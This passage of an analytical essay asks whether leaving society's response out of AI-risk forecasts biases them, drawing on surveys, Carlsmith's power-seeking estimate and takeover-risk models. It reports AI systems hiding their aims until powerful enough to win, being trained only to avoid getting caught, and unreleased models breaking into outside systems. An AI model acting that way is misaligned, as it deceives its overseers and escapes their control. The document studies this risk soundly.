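Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If 50 million American subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. That is about a tenth of the revenue that Anthropic alone earned in the third quarter of 2026. A company that truly feared a catastrophe could afford that risk, but the threat of a lawsuit would give a company that didn't want to slow down an excuse not to.

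Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

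Opponents of an antitrust exemption for the leading AI companies suspect that the companies want it to protect themselves from competition. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted that companies were sincere in asking for both safety rules and an antitrust shield (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

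Antitrust specialists mostly think existing law is adequate. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), nearly all the experts who answered opposed a special exemption from Congress, but most welcomed guidance from regulators. One opposed an exemption while acknowledging that fear of being sued might discourage useful cooperation. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

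Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The letters would help, but they wouldn't stop private customers from suing. A slowdown ordered by the government would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

The lawsuit is evidence of a legal threat to cooperation, but none of these accounts identifies a safety agreement that companies gave up because of it.

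### Rules with the wrong target

Barnett's example of hasty regulation is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. To prevent piracy, it made bypassing digital locks illegal, in many cases even for people who weren't infringing copyright. Some critics say this discouraged research on cryptography and made computers less secure.

In 2001 a music industry group warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he could face legal action under the act if he presented a paper on flaws in the group's anti-copying technology. He and his co-authors withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another about four months later. A broad exemption for security research took effect only in 2016, 18 years after the act passed.

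In 2024, some AI researchers sought an exemption to probe generative AI models for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought companies' control over their platforms was a bigger obstacle than the law. A badly written AI law could do more harm. For example, a ban on bypassing a model's safeguards would apply to outside testers who look for weaknesses as well as criminals who exploit them.

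A rule can also measure the wrong thing. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives ask for clear rules instead of case-by-case government decisions about access to the strongest models. But Siméon Campos, an AI startup founder, warns that companies could game the benchmarks in such rules. If a dangerous model passes an official test, people may trust it more than if it had never been tested.

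Even so, Barnett thinks bad regulation would mostly be wasteful rather than catastrophic, reducing risk a little at great cost. Felten's experience fits this, since the law delayed his paper but didn't stop its publication. The 18-year wait for an exemption is more worrying for AI, because even a much shorter delay could last through the whole dangerous period.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. A slower rival should give American developers more time for safety work. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would leave the United States with less influence over China.

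There is some evidence for both effects. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, partly because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. That month, a new American rule extended the controls to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centres. But in December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, but using Huawei's chips to run models frees other chips for training.

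The export controls are only part of the reason for China's push for independence. China set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American controls. But the controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese AI companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, which were worse than Nvidia's.

Whether slowing China's AI development makes the world safer depends on how the leading company uses the extra time. If controls increased an American company's lead over China from six months to twelve, it could spend six months on safety and still keep its original lead. But the controls wouldn't slow its American competitors. If the controls led China to build an independent chip industry, a later agreement could also be harder to enforce. The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on controlling new chips and tracing old ones, which is easier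 when a few companies outside China make most of them.

### Warnings that seem to fail

If people hear that AI is about to cause a disaster and nothing happens, they may ignore the next warning. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found this effect for tornadoes, which killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A typical increase in the false alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12–29%.

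At least one warning about AI looks like a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model for spam and fake news. The company released it nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have brought up the episode ever since.

Earlier failed warnings don't seem to have stopped the public from worrying about AI, since most Americans think it is developing too fast. President Trump has dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", but according to Huamani, he objected that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies, not that earlier warnings had failed. AI warnings also differ from tornado warnings, which people in tornado country hear many times in much the same form and can check the same day. Warnings about AI vary, and many have no date.

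Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm, which is another reason for forecasters to give a separate figure for what would happen without a response.

### Would small accidents help?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could backfire. They describe a rock climber who is four feet up and certain to fall. She asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They argue that if AI is certain to fail eventually, and a more powerful AI would do more damage, then safety measures that only postpone the first failure make it worse. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

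Critics of this argument could reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, that people might limit the damage, or that the benefits of safety measures might outweigh a worse first failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt these replies because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, while an extremely powerful AI would require nearly perfect safeguards. But the argument is strong mainly because it assumes that failure is certain. If safety measures had a good chance of preventing failure altogether, rejecting them might be the bigger mistake.

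A later paper, *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes a narrower argument that doesn't need this assumption. In its main example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development, and a few years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The city's destruction might have led to a ban. The three philosophers therefore recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident into a ban on research into more powerful AI.

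They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. Preventing it saves the victims and may barely affect the chance of a ban. Suppose an accident would raise that chance by 5 percentage points, and a ban would cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 points. Preventing the accident would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (5% of 20). If the same safety work also made later systems safer, lowering that chance by at least one point, prevention would still be better. The argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that work on today's AI but don't help make later systems safer.

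*Automation and Its Discontents*, by Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, gives the main published answer. They doubt it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be needed. They also think the strategy might not work. A company can explain away a small accident as a glitch, a nearly fatal one might come too late, and an AI that hides its aims might cause no accident at all until it was powerful enough to win. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility after it.

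In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they never supported causing accidents. They want more people to work on getting from an accident to an effective policy, which a government could do while also trying to prevent accidents. This answers much of the ethical objection, but it also makes the proposal less radical.

The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the idea that small accidents lead to bans. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that an accident is more likely to produce a ban if it is large, clearly caused by AI and hard to fix with a small change. The 2026 incidents were clearly caused by AI, but they were small and seemed fixable, and governments planned closer supervision rather than a ban. Preventing more incidents of this size would therefore do little to reduce the chance of a ban. An accident that killed thousands of people might have a very different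 effect, but none has happened.

As an alternative, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest letting automation proceed quickly, and perhaps even opposing policies that soften its effects, so that angry workers around the world demand a ban. This could backfire because, as they acknowledge, mass unemployment could also bring authoritarians to power, increase tension between countries and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

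Cappelen and colleagues respond that they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in an industry, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in Europe might also have no effect on American or Chinese policy. AI also becomes harder to remove once an economy depends on it. A campaign that deliberately made workers worse off to recruit them would probably collapse as soon as the workers found out.

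### Which routes have evidence behind them?

The danger of keeping models internal has the most direct evidence, because unreleased models have already broken into outside systems. The accident-prevention argument has the least direct evidence.

| Route | Evidence so far | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|
| State takeover or subsidy | The missile race; OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon | That a state AI project would cut safety more than competing companies do |
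| Internal-only models | Incidents caused by unreleased models; staff debates about keeping models in | That outside pressure, rather than the models' behaviour, keeps them in |
| Antitrust law | A lawsuit based on public calls for restraint | That companies have given up a useful safety agreement |
| Wrong targets | The 1998 copyright law and Felten's delayed paper | That an AI law has raised the risk of catastrophe |
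| Chip controls | Signs of both slower Chinese progress and growing independence | Whether the overall effect is good or bad |
| False alarms | More deaths where tornado warnings are often wrong | That failed AI warnings have reduced later responses |
| Preventing small accidents | None; the 2026 incidents led to supervision, not bans | That a larger accident would produce a lasting ban |

Better policy design would remove much of the danger from most of these routes. A government could require inspections of internal models, write exemptions for researchers, or order a slowdown so that companies needn't agree on one privately. A race between governments is harder to fix through better design, because neither government can end it alone.

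## Does leaving the response out push probability estimates up or down?

Leaving out society's response usually makes catastrophe look more likely than it is, but this overestimate can disappear if enough responses backfire. Its size also depends on whether people would have time to act. Several well-known estimates already include some response, so a reader who lowers them to account for it would count the same response twice.

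### The basic calculation

A response can lower the risk of catastrophe, raise it or leave it unchanged. To find the overall risk, multiply the chance of each kind of response by the risk if that response happens, then add the results:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(response) × P(catastrophe | response)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means "add these up for every kind of response". The bias from leaving out society's response is the risk with no response minus this total. If the bias is positive, the omission made the risk estimate too high.

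Suppose the risk is 30% with no effective response, 10% with a protective one and 45% with one that backfires. The 30% applies both when nobody reacts and when people react without changing anything.

| | Chance of no effective response | Chance of a protective response | Chance of a backfiring response | Overall risk | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection is likelier | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 23% | 7 points too high |
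| Backfiring is likelier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 30% | None |

In the top row, the three kinds of future contribute 9, 5 and 9 percentage points, for a total of 23%. A writer who ignored society's response would estimate 30%. In the bottom row, society responds just as often, but a writer who ignored the response would still get the right answer. Evidence that people will respond to AI is therefore not enough to show that an estimate is too high.

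In this example, a protective response lowers the risk by 20 points and a backfiring one raises it by 15, so the two effects cancel out when backfiring is a third more likely than protection (0.4 versus 0.3). If a backfiring response raised the risk to 70%, the effects would cancel out when backfiring was only half as likely as protection.

Nobody knows the real weights, so the 23% is not a finding. The example is useful because it separates how likely a response is from how much good it would do, which people often treat as one question.

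### Futures that are too fast

The first example treats all futures alike, but in some of them AI might improve too quickly for anyone outside the company to act. Suppose that 40% of futures are like this and carry a 40% risk. In the other 60%, events are slower, and a protective response comes 70% of the time, lowering the risk from 20% to 5%.

If nobody ever responded, the total risk would be 28% (0.4 × 40% from the fast futures plus 0.6 × 20% from the slower ones). With the response, the average risk in the slower futures falls to 9.5%, and the total falls to about 22%. The response usually comes, and it removes three quarters of the risk in the slower futures when it does, but it lowers the total by less than a quarter. Even a response that always came and removed all the risk in the slower futures would leave a total of 16%, all from the fast ones.

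The result depends heavily on how many futures are too fast:

| Share of futures too fast for a response | Risk if nobody responds | Risk with the response | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 12.6% | 9.5 points |
| 40% | 28% | 21.7% | 6.3 points |
| 70% | 34% | 30.9% | 3.2 points |

Someone who expects a sudden intelligence explosion can therefore agree with Barnett that society will respond to AI and still barely change their estimate. But a response might still reduce the risk in some fast futures. If an official with the power to order an immediate shutdown did so in a quarter of all fast futures, and this halved the risk in those cases, the total would fall by another 2 percentage points.

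Comparing futures with and without a response can also overstate how much responding reduces the risk, because most of the futures without one are the fast ones, which were more dangerous anyway. Across these hypothetical futures, a catastrophe occurs in 5% of those where society responds and 34% of those where it doesn't, a difference of 29 points. In the slower futures, where people can act, responding cuts the risk by 15 points.

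To measure the bias properly, a forecaster has to estimate how dangerous the *same* set of futures would be if nobody acted. That figure is 28% here, and using 34% instead would make the bias look almost twice as large as it is. The same error can also make the bias look too small. If people responded mainly when the danger was already severe, catastrophe might be more common in the futures where they responded, even if every response helped.

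### What 272 experts expected from mitigation

Few actual estimates of this kind exist. The largest set comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

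The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two futures:

- **Business as usual:** organisations and governments continue their existing practices "but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations".
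- **Pragmatic mitigations:** organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
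|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, they put only 5 that high, although none of the 24 fell below 5%. They evidently thought affordable measures could remove nearly half the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities and more than half the risk from racing. In their view, a forecast that ignored such measures could be much too high.

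The size of the error is unknown because the study assumes the mitigations happen and doesn't estimate how likely they are. If they had an even chance of happening, the overall figure for dangerous capabilities would be about 17%, and the business-as-usual figure would be about 5 points too high. If they had a one in five chance, it would be only 2 points too high. The error can't exceed 9.5 points, which is the whole difference between the two futures.

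Saeri and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that mitigations will happen automatically. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for managing these risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. But competition puts a developer that slows down for safety at a disadvantage, and it gives developers a motive to press governments for weaker rules. Competition could therefore keep both groups from acting.

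The survey also doesn't include a future in which society's response backfires. Its business-as-usual future assumes some response, because existing practices in the autumn of 2025 included some European rules for general-purpose models and the developers' own safety tests. The 21.5% is therefore the risk without any *further* effort, and the risk with no response at all would presumably be higher.

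These percentages are chances of catastrophic harm, not of an AI takeover. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion in 2021 prices, so a cyberattack that cost as much would qualify. For comparison, the study cites forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI disaster killing about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

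The researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigation short because they feared that details would steer the answers, so one expert may have imagined a strict licensing law and another a few extra tests. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had put themselves forward, so they may have been gloomier than other experts. Any such pessimism matters less for the comparison than for the raw figures, because someone too gloomy about both futures could still be right about the proportion of the risk that mitigation would remove. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

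*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) does estimate the risk of takeover. It describes five levels of effort, labeled with letters that don't all match those in *AI 2040*. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% at the highest level, where strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work, and at 75% at the lowest, where hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Intermediate levels include the US government securing a lead of one to three years and a leading company using a lead of two to nine months.

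On these figures, moving 10 points of probability from the bottom level to the top would lower the total risk by 6.8 points. Two people could agree with all of Greenblatt's conditional estimates and still reach totals tens of points apart because they disagreed about politics. But the estimates are one researcher's judgement, and some of the range reflects choices by the AI companies rather than society's response.

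### Do published estimates already include a response?

The best-known detailed estimate of takeover risk is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021 and revised in 2022. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated how likely each was if all the earlier ones had happened.

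| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Where society's response comes in |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI agents that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at some important tasks | 65% | – |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | – |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Regulation, liability and public anger make unsafe AI less attractive |
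| Some of these agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may have acted on earlier warnings |
| The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | The world may still contain it |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | – |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's estimate accounts for society's response. He expected "a good number of warning shots" before any trillion-dollar disaster, so the fourth step can happen only if people fail to act on them adequately. He also described how a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws and treaties, and perhaps even worldwide bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand.

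If Carlsmith had treated the fourth and fifth steps as certain, his total would have been about 20% instead of 5%. Everything that might stop AI at those two steps therefore lowered his estimate by roughly a factor of four at most. Society's response accounts for only part of that reduction, because he also considered limits on what the AI systems could do. Someone who reduced his 5% by another quarter, as in the first invented example, would get less than 4%, but would be counting some of the response twice.

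He also gave reasons for pessimism. As in Karnofsky's story, developers might teach AI only to avoid getting caught. More capable systems would avoid misbehaving when it was unwise, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grew. Less cautious developers might carry on even if everyone understood the problem.

Other people used the same steps and reached very different answers. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote the Sable story, put the total probability above 77%, partly because he expected civilisation to respond incompetently even to clear warnings. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that the forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, to review the argument. Splitting an estimate into steps lets a reader check whether two people disagree about the technology or about society.

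Carlsmith's numbers are now mainly of historical interest. By late 2026 his first two steps were close to settled, since AI agents were doing day-long software tasks and breaking into real computer systems, and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. If both steps were certain, his other four numbers would multiply to about 10%. But he chose those numbers for a period ending in 2070. If the technology came decades earlier, society would have less time to learn from failures, and his estimates for the fourth and fifth steps might be too low.

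Sienicki and Sienicki divide the response more finely but don't give probabilities. In their outline of an AI disaster, attempts to intervene have to fail before the harm spreads across civilisation, and attempts to preserve or rebuild have to fail before it becomes permanent. Many takeover stories cover only the first failure. If a disaster left many people alive, an estimate based only on that failure would leave out the chance of recovery. This omission would matter less in a story like *AI 2027*, where the AI kills almost everyone.

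### A ban as one way to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead. They describe four ways in which humanity could avoid destruction by AI:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us.
4. People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

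Catastrophe happens only if all four protections fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

Of the four numbers multiplied to estimate the risk, the one for a ban represents society's response most directly. If a scenario leaves out any chance of a ban and changes nothing else, that number drops out and the estimated risk rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the chance that the ban would have worked. The paper gives sample calculations for several imaginary forecasters, and the last column of the table shows the results without the ban.

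| Imaginary forecaster | Chance that a ban works | Risk with a possible ban | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Optimist about bans | 30% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Optimist about alignment | 20% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Leaving out the response doubles the moderate optimist's risk estimate but raises the pessimist's by only a ninth, because the pessimist already thinks the response would fail. The strong optimist's estimate rises the most in proportion, increasing tenfold, but remains tiny. In percentage points, the largest rise is for the optimist about bans.

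Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles to a ban. People disagree about whether AI is an existential threat, governments and companies want its benefits, and each of them fears that rivals will continue if it stops. The ban would also have to last a very long time, because the paper is about survival over a few thousand years. A treaty that held for 30 years would be a major political success but would not on its own count as survival.

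But even a temporary ban could improve the other protections because, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out, it would give researchers more time to work on alignment and oversight. Suppose that losing the chance of a ban also lowered the moderate optimist's estimate that each of those two protections would work from 50% to 40%. The risk would then be 18%, not 12.5%, so deleting the ban and changing nothing else understates how much protection society loses.

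Leaving the response out could also push estimates down, because the response itself could add to the risk. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that if workers forced a ban through, they might stigmatise alignment research along with other AI work. A ban that covered only the use of AI, while research continued, could end with the sudden release of much more powerful systems.

The four-part model has no obvious place for such effects. If the other numbers stay the same, adding a possible ban can only reduce the risk, which rules out backfiring by assumption. To include backfiring, a forecaster has to lower the later chances of alignment or oversight in futures where people attempt a ban. The model also spreads society's response across several of its parts, since regulation is one of the safeguards that oversight would rely on.

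Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that, for choosing a safety strategy, the probability of doom *given* that strategy may be more useful than the overall probability, which includes assumptions about people's choices. This point applies to all of these estimates. For example, a minister deciding whether to support a treaty learns little from a forecast that already includes an assumption about her decision.

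### Does the response explain why forecasters disagree?

Estimates of AI risk differ enormously. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that this is at least partly because some people assume, without saying so, that there will be strict regulation or heavy investment in safety, while others don't.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical, and tested several explanations for their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.12%. If both groups agreed that the risk was 20% without a response from society, assumptions about the response could explain the gap only if the sceptics were almost certain that it would remove more than 99% of the risk. Nobody in the worked examples or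 the Delphi study expects anything close to that.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the two groups would also look for different evidence. The questions that mattered most to the worried group tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these didn't seem to matter much to the disagreement between the groups.

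A warning incident, such as a demonstration of harmful power-seeking, should affect a sceptic's estimate in two opposite ways. It would be evidence that AI is more dangerous than she thought, but it could also provoke a response that makes the world safer. As an invented example, suppose an incident convinces her that the risk without a response is 10%, up from 1%, and also raises the chance of a protective response from 20% to 70%. If such a response removes two thirds of the risk, her overall estimate rises from about 0.9% to about 5%. A forecaster who ignored the response would raise the estimate to 10%.

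The incidents of 2026 were a weak test of this. AI agents broke into real systems, but Anthropic judged that the models in the cases it examined were recklessly pursuing their assigned tasks. A sceptic could reasonably say that this wasn't the kind of power-seeking she had in mind.

The institute also found that the two groups disagreed less about longer periods than about shorter ones. Some sceptics may therefore expect the dangerous changes to come later rather than never. If so, they are implicitly allowing society more time to prepare. More time would not guarantee safety, because people would also have to keep their protections working over centuries.

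### Why a detailed story can seem likelier than it is

A scenario can distort a reader's probability estimate even if it doesn't include one. Adding details to a story makes it less probable, since every detail has to be true, but often makes it easier to believe. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to a scenario can make professional forecasters rate it as more likely. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. The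 invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

If an AI scenario has ten essential steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. A reader who finds each step believable may estimate a much higher chance. Leaving out society's response makes this overestimate worse if it hides points where events could have gone differently, such as a vote, a lawsuit or a strike.

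Including society's response in a scenario doesn't necessarily make readers' probability estimates more accurate. A scenario could describe in convincing detail how the hearings collapse, the judge defers and the treaty fails, and readers might become more confident that every response must fail. A vivid story of rescue can likewise make them too confident that a response will succeed. The safest approach is to use a single scenario to show how something could happen, and to take the estimate of how likely it is from another source.

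Splitting a risk into many steps creates the opposite danger. People hesitate to give any step a probability very close to 100%, so a longer list tends to produce a lower total. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%, even if the person who chose those numbers thought the outcome was almost certain. Carlsmith recognised this problem and also wrote a version with three steps, which again came to about 5%. The agreement between the two versions is only weak reassurance, since he deliberately kept their numbers consistent.

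The forecaster Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards estimates that are too low, because Carlsmith asks how humanity could fail to avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

In Carlsmith's version, a good response at any one of several steps prevents the catastrophe, whereas in Lifland's the response itself has several steps that must all succeed. Suppose people have an 80% chance of noticing the danger, a 60% chance of agreeing what to do, a 60% chance of doing it in time and a 70% chance of keeping it up. The response then succeeds only about 20% of the time, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

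A careful forecaster would get the same answer from either direction. In practice people don't, so it helps to make an estimate each way and look for the step that causes the difference. A catastrophe could also happen in many different ways. Ten scenarios might each have only a 2% chance, but if no two of them could both happen, the total would be 20%. Showing that one scenario is unlikely, or that society would prevent it, therefore doesn't settle the overall risk.

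### When a forecast changes the response

The calculations so far used a fixed chance for each response, but publishing a forecast can change that chance. The mechanic's warning is a simple case because it persuades drivers to replace their brakes, which can only help. Alarm about AI could lead to a response that protects people or one that backfires, so a frightening forecast might make the outcome it predicts less likely or more likely.

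Suppose, as before, that the risk is 30% with no effective response, 10% with a protective one and 45% with one that backfires. In the first case, alarm always helps, and each 10 points of published risk adds 20 points to the chance of a protective response. If a forecaster publishes 30%, a protective response becomes 60% likely and the true risk falls to 18%. The forecaster would have to publish about 21% for the estimate to match the true risk after publication.

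Now suppose that alarm mostly pushes governments into a race, so that each 10 percentage points of published risk adds 5 points to the chance of a protective response and 15 points to the chance of a backfiring one. Publishing 30% would then raise the true risk to about 34%. The forecaster would look slightly too optimistic, even though the forecast had caused the extra risk. In this case, a writer who exaggerated the risk to get people to act would do harm.

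Sometimes no published risk estimate can be accurate, because the true risk jumps at some point instead of changing smoothly with the estimate. Suppose governments would sign an effective treaty if the published risk were 25% or more, and do nothing otherwise. If the treaty would cut the true risk from 30% to 10%, any estimate of 25% or more would be too high, and any estimate below 25% would be too low.

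Political decisions often have thresholds like this, since a parliament either passes a law or doesn't. But governments rarely act on one number alone, so the jump would probably be less sharp. Most forecasts also have too few readers to change much. *AI 2027* may be an exception, since the American vice president has read it. But nobody has measured whether it made a treaty or a race more likely.

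Conditional estimates avoid the problem, but as with the Delphi study, readers can't combine them into an overall figure without a probability for each response. A forecaster who publishes conditional estimates can give those probabilities separately and revise them when governments start to act.
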